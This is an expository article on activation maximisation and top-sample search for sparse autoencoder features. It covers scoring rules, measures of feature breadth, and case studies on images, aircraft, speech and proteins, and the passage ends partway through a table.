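# Activation maximisation for sparse features and its limits outside images

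## What is a sparse feature, and what does it mean to maximise its activation?

Activation maximisation is a method for interpreting neural networks. A researcher picks one unit inside a network, looks for the inputs that make it most active, and asks what those inputs have in common. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) compares the method to a 1959 experiment in which Hubel and Wiesel found a neuron in a cat's visual cortex that fired strongly for a bar of light, but only at certain positions and orientations. Erhan and colleagues proposed the method for artificial neural networks in 2009. Early work applied it to the neurons of image models. Since 2023, many researchers have instead applied it to the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are small networks trained to break a larger model's internal state into parts that are easier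 to interpret. They have also extended it from images to text, proteins, sound and other data.

### Activations and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by learned weights, adds constants, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The list at a given layer is the activation vector $x$, and its length $d$ is the layer's dimension. A language model has one such vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and an image model has one for each position in a grid over the image. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly uses two small language models whose vectors have 512 and 1,024 entries.

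A single neuron often stands for more than one thing, which makes it harder to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons.

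A little algebra shows how that can work. Suppose the model represents each concept $i$ by a direction $g_i$ of length one, and that an activation vector is a sum $x = \sum_i a_i g_i$, where $a_i$ is the amount of concept $i$ present. Measuring $x$ along the direction of concept $k$ gives

$$g_k \cdot x = a_k + \sum_{i \neq k} a_i \,(g_i \cdot g_k).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other concepts. It vanishes if all the directions are perpendicular, but a space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ perpendicular directions. With more concepts than that, some of the products $g_i \cdot g_k$ must be nonzero, and the interference stays small only if few other concepts are present at the same time. Sparsity keeps it small because any one sentence or picture contains very few of the concepts that a model can represent, so most terms in the sum are zero.

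Elhage and colleagues studied the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained small networks to store features of differing importance, such as five features in two dimensions, and varied how rarely the features occurred. Sparse features ended up sharing dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the general condition as far fewer simultaneously active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

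Researchers now disagree about how mixed real neurons are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is a neuron's positive or negative activations taken separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They measured what a neuron adds to the model's output, so a neuron that adds one concept at a time can still fire on unrelated inputs. One of their neurons adds the name John both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes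 UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The essay's own technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE rewrites the activation vector $x$ as a longer vector $z$ in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from it. In the form that Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, use, the encoder and decoder are

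$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $z$ has $n$ entries, where $n$ is usually several times $d$, so $W_{\text{enc}}$ is $n \times d$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ is $d \times n$. Each entry $z_j$ is the activation of one feature, computed from the input using row $j$ of the encoder and its bias. Column $j$ of the decoder is the direction that feature $j$ contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The reconstruction is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

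Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ gives more zeros and a worse reconstruction. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs of 16,384 features on an image model. In the ReLU version that they selected, about 379 features were active on an average image patch, or a little over 2%.

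The L1 penalty has a side effect. It charges for every unit of activation, so it pushes down the values of features that ought to be active as well as removing those that ought not. Gao and colleagues avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) with a TopK encoder:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

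TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The researcher chooses the number of active features directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it, and the loss needs no sparsity penalty. A zero activation may mean only that $k$ other features were larger on that input.

Neither loss refers to meaning. Researchers hope that the lowest-loss way to rebuild activations from a few pieces is to use the pieces the model itself works with, and in many cases the learned features do look like such pieces. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that is active mostly on apostrophes, whereas the model dimension that best represented apostrophes also carried other information. But training gives each feature only an index, not a description. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, distinguish a feature, which is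 a number, from a concept, which is a quality that an input has or lacks and that a person can describe in words. They count a feature as interpretable when its values track the presence of a single concept. Someone still has to identify that concept, commonly starting with inputs on which $z_j$ is large.

### Synthesis and dataset search

Let $s$ be an input to the model, such as an image, and let $z_j(s)$ be the activation of feature $j$ once the model has processed $s$ and the SAE has encoded the result. Activation maximisation comes in two forms. Synthesis looks for the best input of any kind:

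$$s^* = \arg\max_{s}\ \big[\, z_j(s) - R(s) \,\big].$$

$R$ is a regulariser, a penalty that grows as the input becomes less natural. No formula gives the answer outright, so the researcher starts from some input and improves it by gradient ascent,

$$s \leftarrow s + \eta\, \frac{\partial}{\partial s}\big[\, z_j(s) - R(s) \,\big],$$

with a small step size $\eta$. This is the machinery of ordinary training turned round: the weights stay fixed and the input changes. Zhu and Cangelosi take 1,000 such steps per picture. The procedure finds a local maximum, and a different starting point may lead to a different one.

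Dataset search applies the same criterion to a fixed collection $D$ of real inputs:

$$s^*_D = \arg\max_{s \in D}\ z_j(s).$$

In practice, researchers keep the ten or twenty highest-scoring samples instead of only the top one, because a single sample has too many properties for anyone to tell which of them activates the feature.

Synthesis does not depend on which examples a dataset contains. It can also separate what activates a feature from what only appears alongside it. If every bicycle in a dataset is on a road, the top samples cannot show whether a feature depends on the bicycle or the road, whereas gradient ascent adds to an image only what raises the activation.

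However, the search can produce inputs unlike any natural data. Zhu and Cangelosi explain that the gradient of an image model often has large components at high spatial frequencies, so gradient ascent on raw pixels tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a viewer. Much the same procedure yields adversarial examples, which are images with imperceptible changes that make a model misclassify them. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, also report that unconstrained results differ greatly from real images. Remedies include optimising the image's frequency components instead of its pixels, and randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image between steps so that fragile patterns do not persist. The method is harder to apply to text, because words are discrete and a small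 step from one word does not lead to another, but researchers have used it to synthesise time series.

Dataset search never returns an unnatural input, needs no gradient, and works on any data that the model accepts. But if the dataset doesn't contain what a feature responds to, the search returns only the nearest matches, and a reader can't tell from them that a better match exists elsewhere.

### The image case

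The two forms work well together, and researchers learned to combine them by working with images. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) returned to the image classifier that had been the focus of early mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks. Polysemantic neurons had blocked much of that earlier work. Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as neurons, and compared a synthesised image for each feature with a set of real images. The real images were drawn at random from ten equal intervals between zero and the feature's highest activation, to guard against the "interpretability illusion" that top samples alone can create.

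One feature in the second layer is a fairly clean detector of brightness gradients. Earlier attempts to classify the neuron most involved in it had failed. The SAE split that neuron into features for brightness gradients of several orientations, colour contrast and more complex textures. It also split a known "double curve" detector, a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations, into three features: one for each curve and a leftover double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the leftover feature was a fault of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a heavier L1 penalty. In these, the maximum activation of the leftover feature fell, while that of each single-curve feature rose.

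Gorton presents these as chosen examples from an early study, without a systematic count. The evidence is stronger for the curve detectors than for the rest. Earlier researchers had found a family of neurons that respond to curves at various orientations, but some orientations had no neuron. Gorton found features that fill several of these gaps, and showed this by measuring their responses to artificial curves across a range of orientations and radii. These measurements don't depend on anyone's impression of a row of pictures.

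Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied synthesis to an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise over many time-steps, up to 1,000 here, and a feature may be active at some steps and not at others. So they first recorded, for each step, how often a feature was among the 20 most active across the training images. They then picked up to three peaks in that profile and ran gradient ascent separately at each. They ran the ascent in the model's compressed representation of images and penalised values that its decoder had rarely received in training. Starting from random noise produced only noise for every SAE feature they tried in this comparison, so they started from a picture generated with the feature artificially turned up.

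Feature 10331 produced a human figure at two of its three peaks. Its activation reached 6.7 at step 621, 3.4 at step 381 and 1.8 at step 121, where the images were plain and resembled the starting picture. Of the three peaks, step 621 was the one where the feature was active least often. How often a feature is active and how strongly an input can activate it are different quantities, and a researcher who had examined only the time-step where the feature was active most often would have missed the strongest response.

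Optimising images for feature 9984 produced delicate strokes running from top left to bottom right at every peak. The images drove its activation to 10.6 at one step and to between 7 and 8 at the others, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation. They show clearly what activates the feature, but at two to three times its normal activation. High activation does not guarantee a clear image. A channel of the same layer, optimised without the SAE, reached 14.3 against a normal range of 3 to 5, but its image was a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. The regulariser also affects the result. The image for SAE feature 14 looked like a muddy crowd until Szokalski and Modrzejewski required more robustness to shifts and rotations, which turned it into a tangle of cables that matched the real samples. They judged all of this by eye, in one layer of one model, because there is no accepted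 measure of interpretability.

### What the viewer has to supply

Both forms of the method produce only inputs, and a person has to look at them and identify the concept they share. With pictures this usually takes a second or two and no training, which is a large part of why the method became popular. It is mostly possible with text as well. Peng and colleagues show a feature whose top headlines mention marches, riots and people taking to the streets, and any reader would recognise the concept as "protest".

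Even in images, people can miss the pattern a feature responds to. The real samples for feature 9984 had no object or texture in common, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski say the diagonal layout was not obvious until they saw the synthesised strokes. A famous polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers for years thought were unrelated. Cammarata now argues that both contain a pointed, V-shaped contour and, according to IBTimes UK, that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. If that is right, specialists in vision models overlooked a visible pattern. Amino acid sequences and sensor readings contain far fewer visual cues.

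## How are a feature's most-activating samples found and inspected?

Dataset search finds the most-activating samples for every feature of an SAE in a single pass over a collection of inputs. The algorithm is simple, but it has several settings, and researchers who choose different settings can get different samples for the same feature.

### The procedure

For text, a sample is usually a window of a fixed number of consecutive tokens from a longer document. The researcher chooses a dataset, cuts it into windows and runs the model on each. The SAE encodes the activation vector at every position in the window, producing a table $Z$ with a row for each position and a column for each feature. A scoring rule reduces each column to one number, the feature's score for that window. The program keeps a running list of the highest-scoring windows for each feature. After processing all the data, it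 removes near-duplicates and displays the remaining windows with the active positions marked. The procedure is the same for images, with an image in place of the window and patches in place of tokens.

```
for each window s in the dataset:
    X = model activations at the chosen layer      (positions × d)
    Z = SAE encoder applied to X                   (positions × n)
    drop the rows for padding and start markers
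    for each feature j that is active anywhere in s:
        count[j] = count[j] + 1
        score = maximum (or mean) of column j of Z
        if list[j] has fewer than K entries, or score > its lowest score:
            add (score, s) to list[j]
            if list[j] now has more than K entries, delete the lowest

for each feature j with count[j] at or above the minimum:
    sort list[j], remove near-duplicates, keep the first k
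    display each window with its active positions marked
```

The running list is normally a min-heap, a data structure that gives immediate access to its smallest entry, so one comparison is enough to decide whether to add a new window. $K$ should be larger than $k$ because removing duplicates shortens the list. The line about padding and start markers concerns positions that contain no text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, discarded activations on the start marker for one family of models because the SAEs had not been trained on that position.

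Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) took samples for *SAEVerbalizer* from Neuronpedia, a website that has a page for each feature of many SAEs. They treated two snippets as duplicates if they matched apart from capitalisation and spacing, and kept up to 12 per feature. A rule like this doesn't remove near-duplicates, so a legal notice that recurs with a different date can still fill several places. Each snippet included up to 18 tokens on either side of the token with the highest activation. They marked that token and, separately, every stretch with at least 60% of its activation.

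The marks show the reader where to look for an explanation of the activation. Most large language models process text from left to right, so the activation at a marked token can depend only on that token and the text before it.

### Memory and computation

For an SAE with 131,072 features and $K = 20$, the lists hold 2.6 million entries, or about 30 megabytes at 12 bytes each. The full table of activations over 10 million tokens has 1.3 trillion cells, or about 5 terabytes at four bytes each. Storing only the non-zero values takes much less space. The SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied have fewer than 60 active features per token, so 10 million tokens give at most 600 million values, or about 5 gigabytes with their indices.

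Even one batch of 4,096 tokens produces a table of about 2 gigabytes for the same SAE. This can strain a graphics processor, so it can make sense to process the features in groups. *SAEDashboard* (Decode Research, 2024), an open-source program that produces feature pages, has a setting for this, and its example uses groups of 64.

The encoder adds $n \times d$ multiplications per token. For 131,072 features on the language model Gemma 2 9B, where $d$ is 3,584, that is about 470 million, or roughly 5% of the model's own computation. The search therefore takes little more computation than running the model over the dataset. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that one pass over 24 million tokens took about 5 hours on a single A100 processor and produced about 12 gigabytes of stored activations per layer. It used 16,000-feature transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output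 instead of rebuilding its activations. The search takes the same amount of computation whether the researcher then inspects ten features or all of them, so the computation per inspected feature is much lower when the whole dictionary is studied.

### Choosing the data

The choice of dataset affects how often features activate. Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, using 10 million tokens of web text in windows of 256 tokens. In an average layer, 15% of the features never activated and 30% activated no more than 200 times. On the Pile, a dataset closer to the SAE's training data, 1% never activated and 15% activated fewer than 200 times.

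Window length also had a large effect. With windows of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, 5% of features never activated. A feature that depends on a long stretch of earlier text may have no chance to activate in a 256-token window. A smaller SAE on the same model, with 16,000 features, was less affected, and only about 10% of its features activated fewer than 200 times on the web text. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data.

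Public feature pages vary just as much. One Neuronpedia page draws on 238,145 windows of 512 tokens from chat data (about 122 million tokens), and another draws on 24,576 windows of 128 tokens from the Pile (about 3 million). A feature active on one token in a million would appear about 122 times in the larger dataset and about three times in the smaller. A reader comparing the two pages could easily mistake an effect of the dataset for a difference between the features.

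A minimum density is used because of rare features. If only seven windows activate a feature, its top-20 list has seven entries, and the last activation may be barely above zero. A minimum count removes such lists, but it also removes rare, meaningful features that might have met the minimum in a larger dataset.

The number of samples kept, $k$, can also change how a feature is interpreted. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for features that are active on one word and its variants. One criterion was purity, the share of a feature's 20 top-activating tokens that are the most common word, which had to be at least 0.6, or 12 of the 20. Suppose a feature's five strongest tokens are all "seven" and the next fifteen are fifteen other numbers. Its purity is 1 at $k = 5$ and 0.25 at $k = 20$. Someone who sees only the top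 five will call it a feature for the word "seven", while someone who sees all twenty will call it a feature for numbers.

### Maximum or mean

The scoring rule decides which windows count as the strongest. Take one feature and three windows of four steps each:

| Window | Activations | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 9, 0 | 9 | 2.25 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

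Ranking them by the maximum gives A, C, B, and ranking them by the mean gives the reverse order. With $k = 1$, a researcher would see a brief spike when using the maximum but a steady low response when using the mean.

The mean is the share of positions where the feature is active multiplied by its average activation at those positions, which gives ¼ × 9 for A, 1 × 3 for B and ½ × 5 for C. It therefore favours windows where the feature is active at many positions, while the maximum depends only on the strongest activation. For a feature that marks one word, the mean ranks the right windows too low because most of their positions are zero. For a feature that marks a language or a writing style, the maximum may pick windows because of one unusually high value. The mean also depends on how the data is cut into windows. If A is extended by four zeros, its mean halves to 1.125 and its maximum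 stays at 9.

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the same trade-off for whole activation vectors. The mean dilutes signals that are present at only a few tokens, while the maximum preserves them but is more sensitive to outliers. The paper tested both rules, and a third that uses only the last token's activation, on detecting environmental, social and governance content. The last token worked best for environmental content, and the maximum worked best for social and governance content.

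The argument for the last token is that only it has access to the entire text in a left-to-right model. *Follow the Features* (2026) used it to choose training examples for a language model and found it slightly better than the mean, with a combined benchmark score of 4.18 against 3.68. However, it would be a poor default for retrieving samples to read, because it gives both A and C a score of zero.

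Researchers sometimes use more than one rule to score images in the same paper. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) summarise an image by its highest patch activation when they need one value per image, but they select the ten images for interpreting a feature by the average activation over patches. The phrase "top images" is therefore ambiguous unless the rule is stated.

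### Aircraft patches, routes and word contexts

Treating each position as a separate sample avoids having to choose how to combine a feature's activations across an image. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 8,192 features on a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft. The network divides each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, so the roughly 1,000 test images give about 49,000 patches. For each feature, Sharma kept the 50 patches with the strongest activations. Several of these can be neighbouring patches from the same photograph, because the procedure doesn't exclude them.

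Sharma then ranked the features by the mean activation of their 50 patches, looked through the top 100 and picked eight for further tests because they were visually interpretable and varied. Even among these eight, some features don't clearly match a single concept. Feature 1420 is active mainly on flap track fairings, the pods under a wing that cover the flap machinery, but also on various parts of the fuselage. All 50 patches for feature 2545 come from Boeing 737s, and most show the rear landing gear, with some of the engine. It is unclear from the patches alone whether this feature represents landing gear or the Boeing 737.

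The tests also showed that much of what activates a feature lies outside its top patch. Blurring that patch lowered the feature's activation by 0.31 on average, while blurring the 3 × 3 block around it lowered it by 1.58. This is a good reason to display the complete photograph as well, as Sharma did. Blurring the larger block changed the network's prediction in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random block. Setting the feature itself to zero across the whole image never changed the prediction, which suggests that the regions in the samples mattered to the network but no single feature determined its output.

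Some data means little one sample at a time. Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, studied a network that solves the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. Each instance had 100 points, and a feature has one activation per point. They scored an instance by the mean over its points,

$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} z_{t,j},$$

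where $N$ is the number of points and $z_{t,j}$ is the activation of feature $j$ on point $t$. This score helped them to sort features by their relevance to different types of instance.

To show what a feature responds to, ten instances were plotted on the same axes, with brightness showing activation and marker shape identifying the instance. Each instance is a random scatter of 100 points and has little visible structure alone, but the combined 1,000 points make it easy to see when a feature is active along the edges of the square or on one side of a line. Some features responded to points on the outer boundary, others to dense clusters or to dividing lines between regions.

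The ten instances were not a top-$k$ list, so the plot shows inactive points alongside active ones, and a viewer can see where the feature stops activating. Overlaying the instances makes boundary points harder to identify, because whether a point is on the boundary depends on the other points in its own instance, and only the marker shapes distinguish one instance from another. Narad and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational, and did not test whether these features affect the route.

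In text, one common word can fill a feature's list of top samples. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, designed a retrieval rule partly to prevent this. Their SAE, RouteSAE, takes its input from whichever of several layers a small routing network selects. They searched 10 million tokens and kept contexts with an activation above 15, rather than only the strongest context for each feature. They grouped these by the token that was active, kept the two strongest in each group and dropped any feature with fewer than four contexts. The samples for an Olympics feature can then include "Olympic", "Olympics" and "Olympian" instead of repeating one of them.

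At this threshold RouteSAE kept more than 4,000 features, an ordinary TopK SAE more than 3,000 and a ReLU SAE just over 1,000. A crosscoder, which combines all the layers, kept about 200. Shi and colleagues warn that the crosscoder result may only mean that 15 is the wrong threshold for it. The warning applies to other SAEs too, since an activation of 15 has no fixed meaning across SAEs. The four-context minimum can also conflict with the grouping. If the count comes after trimming to two contexts per token, a feature that is active on only one token, the kind Cho and colleagues set out to study, can never pass, however clear its meaning.

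### The inspection page

Researchers usually read the samples on a page that also shows statistics about the feature. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini built such a tool, SAEfarer, for text classifiers (*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Their main example is a model that labels news articles as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. The SAE for this model has 6,144 features, eight of which are active on each token.

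The page for a feature shows snippets from the articles with the highest activations, with a coloured line under each token to show its activation. A histogram groups articles by their maximum activation and shows how many fall into each band. Below it, a heatmap shows the model's average probability for each class in each band. For a feature that is active on sports statistics, the probability of Sports is high in every band. A confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted ones, covers only the articles that activate the feature.

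A user can also use the matrix to choose which features to read. Ranking features by the share of their articles that are Sci/Tech but that the model labels Business helps the user find those associated with that mistake. The ranking gives faint and strong activations equal weight, and it shows only correlation.

Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* describes a similar page for models that generate text. The page lists positive and negative logits instead of classes. These are the tokens that the feature makes the model more or less likely to output next. In both tools, users can type their own text and see the activation on each token.

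Five PhD students in interpretability research each spent 30 minutes using SAEfarer on the news model. They liked the rankings, but several wanted to see the full article, not just a few words around the peak activation. In some cases they couldn't tell whether the model was wrong or the article was mislabelled. A snippet copied from the samples and pasted into the text box also did not always produce the same activation, because some of the original activation came from the rest of the article.

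### From samples to a tested description

Researchers read the samples to form a hypothesis about the feature, for example that it is active on sports statistics. Often they can't form one. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen features from one SAE on the language model Gemma 3 27B and found no coherent pattern in the top samples for 155 of them.

If the samples show a pattern, the researcher tests it on new inputs, because the samples that suggested it can't also confirm it. These inputs should include near misses as well as clear cases. For the sports feature, near misses might be election results, share prices and a match report without any figures. If election results also activate the feature, the label "sports statistics" is too narrow.

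Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, turned this into a score. Their system uses a language model for the whole job, including writing the inputs, but a person could apply the same test. It takes a set $P$ of prompts that should activate feature $j$ and a set $B$ of near misses that should not, and computes

$$\text{Act} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{s \in P} \mathbf{1}[z_j(s) > \tau], \qquad \text{Bnd} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{s \in B} \mathbf{1}[z_j(s) \le \tau].$$

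The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $\tau$ is an activation threshold. Act is the share of expected activations that occur, and Bnd is the share of near misses that leave the feature at or below the threshold. A description passes only if both are at least 0.8. Suppose nine of ten sentences with sports statistics activate the feature, but four of ten near misses activate it too. Act is then 0.9 and Bnd is 0.6, so the description fails and needs to be broader. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.72. A vague description therefore can't get a high overall score by doing well on Act alone.

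On 100 features of a smaller Gemma model, descriptions based on Neuronpedia's samples scored 82.1% at first and 91.4% after up to ten rounds of testing and revision. Liu and colleagues also tried starting without a dataset. They put each token of the model's vocabulary after a start marker and recorded which ones activated the feature. Descriptions based on these tokens scored 72.7% at first and 88.5% after revision. This method saves the computation of a full search when only a few features are of interest, but it misses features that need a paragraph of context to activate.

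## How are features sorted by how broadly they activate?

Researchers often call a feature narrow or broad after looking at its top samples and statistics. These words can refer to four properties: how much the feature's activation strength varies, how often it is active, how much of a sample it covers, and how many kinds of sample activate it. A feature can be narrow in one sense and broad in another, so each property needs its own measure.

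### Four measures of breadth

The activation range is the spread of a feature's non-zero values. A simple measure is the ratio

$$r_j = \frac{Q_{95}(z_j \mid z_j > 0)}{Q_{5}(z_j \mid z_j > 0)},$$

where $Q_{95}$ is the value that 95% of the non-zero activations fall below, and $Q_5$ is the value that 5% fall below. Using percentiles stops one extreme value from determining the result. Dividing removes the scale, which differs between features. A ratio near 1 means that the feature works almost like a switch. The type of SAE also affects the ratio. A JumpReLU SAE, for example, sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero, so a higher threshold removes the smallest values and lowers the ratio.

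A feature's density is the share of positions, or of whole samples, on which it is active. The two measures can differ greatly. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, count token positions, while Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, count images.

Extent is the share of a sample's positions on which the feature is active, averaged over the samples that activate it. If all samples have the same length, it connects the two versions of density:

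$$\text{density over positions} = \text{density over samples} \times \text{mean extent}.$$

This measure of extent ignores the order of the positions. A feature active at steps 1, 4, 7 and 10 of a 12-step sample covers a third of it, but its longest unbroken run is one step. According to *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), features for concepts are commonly active at scattered positions across a passage of text. Such a feature would look narrower by run length than by coverage.

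*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a measure that doesn't require the feature to stay active. Let $p_j^{(t)}$ be the model's activation vector at token $t$, measured along the decoder direction of feature $j$. The persistence after $\tau$ tokens is the share of the initial rise that remains:

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid z_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)} \mid z_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}.$$

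A value of 1 means the whole rise remains, and 0 means the projection has returned to its average. Persistence fell more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones.

Diversity concerns the kinds of sample that activate the feature. Lim and colleagues add up a feature's activations for each image class $c$, giving a total $S_c$, and compute the entropy

$$H_j = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{S_c}{\sum_{c'} S_{c'}}.$$

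The entropy is zero if one class supplies all the activation. It is 0.92 bits if three classes supply 80%, 10% and 10%, and 1.58 bits if the three supply equal shares. The classes can be anything that divides the data. Gerasimov and colleagues use the tokens on which a feature is active. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses the share of combinations of orientation and frequency that activate a feature above a threshold, for a model of neural recordings made while animals watched moving gratings.

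The measures can give conflicting results. For example, suppose a dataset has ten windows of ten tokens each, five about sport and five about politics. Feature A is active on one token in every window, always with a value of 4. Feature B is active on all ten tokens of one sports window, with values rising from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Density over tokens | 10% | 10% |
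| Density over windows | 100% | 10% |
| Mean extent | 10% | 100% |
| Activation range (ratio) | 1 | 6.6 |
| Entropy over the two topics | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Feature A might activate on a punctuation mark and feature B on a style of writing. A page that gave only their density over tokens would show the same number for both.

### Speech recordings: one time-step at a time

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2025) applied an SAE to a small model that identifies speakers. The dataset, JapaneseVowels, contains recordings of nine men saying the Japanese vowels "a" and "e". Each recording has 25 time-steps and 12 channels of coefficients computed from the sound. There are 270 training recordings, 30 per speaker, and 370 test recordings. The model identified the speaker correctly in all but nine of the test recordings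 (97.57%).

They trained the SAE on the output of the MLP (the feed-forward part) in the first of the model's three encoder blocks, so each recording gives 25 activation vectors, one per time-step. The first author's bachelor's thesis, *Adaptation of Mechanistic Interpretability Methods to Time Series Transformers in Classification Tasks* (Kalnare, 2025), explains how to read the features. The researcher chooses a feature and a time-step, ranks the test recordings by the feature's activation at that step, and plots the channels of the top few. The researcher then uses the plots and speaker labels to form a hypothesis, such as that the feature is active at a certain step when a certain channel peaks.

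The main example is feature 15 at step 22, where its highest activation is 0.635. All its top recordings come from speaker 8. They share a peak in channels 2, 5 and 9 and a dip in channel 7 around that step. Kalnāre and colleagues describe the pattern as recurring across multiple speakers, but this can't be right, because the classes are the speakers and the pattern recurs across several recordings of one man.

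Kalnare lists further features:

- Feature 5 highlights speaker 9 at step 23, speaker 8 at step 22 and speaker 7 at step 21. At step 20 its top recordings are ambiguous.
- Feature 41 is strongly active for speaker 3 at various steps. It is also active in a recording of speaker 2 that the model attributed to speaker 3.
- Features 108 and 109 are active mainly for speaker 7, at various steps.

Neither work sorts the features into narrow and broad ones. The list suggests a division between features described at one step and those described at several, but fixing the step makes it impossible to measure how much of a recording a feature is active for. A feature active throughout a recording and one active only at step 22 could produce the same top list for step 22. Fixing the step can also hide a feature's diversity. Feature 5's lists for steps 21 to 23 each point to one speaker, but together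 they cover three, which would give an entropy of 1.58 bits if the three contributed equally.

The four measures would be easy to compute here, but the small dataset limits what the researcher can learn from them. The test set has 370 × 25 = 9,250 positions, so a feature with a density of 1% would be active at about 92 of them. That is enough to roughly estimate a common feature's density, though neighbouring steps of one recording are not independent. A feature that appears in one recording in 1,000 has about a 69% chance of appearing in none of the 370, in which case the researcher could not distinguish it from a dead feature.

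A list of recordings from one speaker is also weaker evidence than it seems. The SAE has more than 100 features, so an example can be chosen from more than 2,500 combinations of feature and time-step. The number of test recordings per speaker also ranges from 24 to 88. Recording length could matter too. The recordings originally had 7 to 29 steps, and the dataset's software padded or cut them to 25. If the padding comes at the end, as is usual, only the longer recordings contain speech at step 22, so speakers who held the vowels longer may fill the list.

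The data is enough to hypothesise that feature 15 detects a pattern typical of speaker 8. This could be tested on recordings of other speakers with the same peaks, or by changing the feature inside the model, an intervention Kalnare describes but did not carry out. Even if the test succeeded, it would be hard to tell from nine men saying the same two vowels whether a feature represents a person's voice or a shape that many people's speech could contain.

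### Proteins: classification by rule

Protein databases contain hundreds of thousands of sequences, many with expert labels, so researchers can measure extent and diversity more reliably. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (ICML 2025), Adams, Bai and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on ESM-2, a language model that learns by predicting hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Each position in a sequence is one amino acid, or residue. The team built a viewer, InterProt, which aligns a feature's top sequences and colours the protein's three-dimensional structure by activation.

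Adams and colleagues sorted the features by the pattern of active residues, using these rules:

| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| Dead | No test sequence activates the feature |
| Not enough data | Fewer than 5 sequences activate it |
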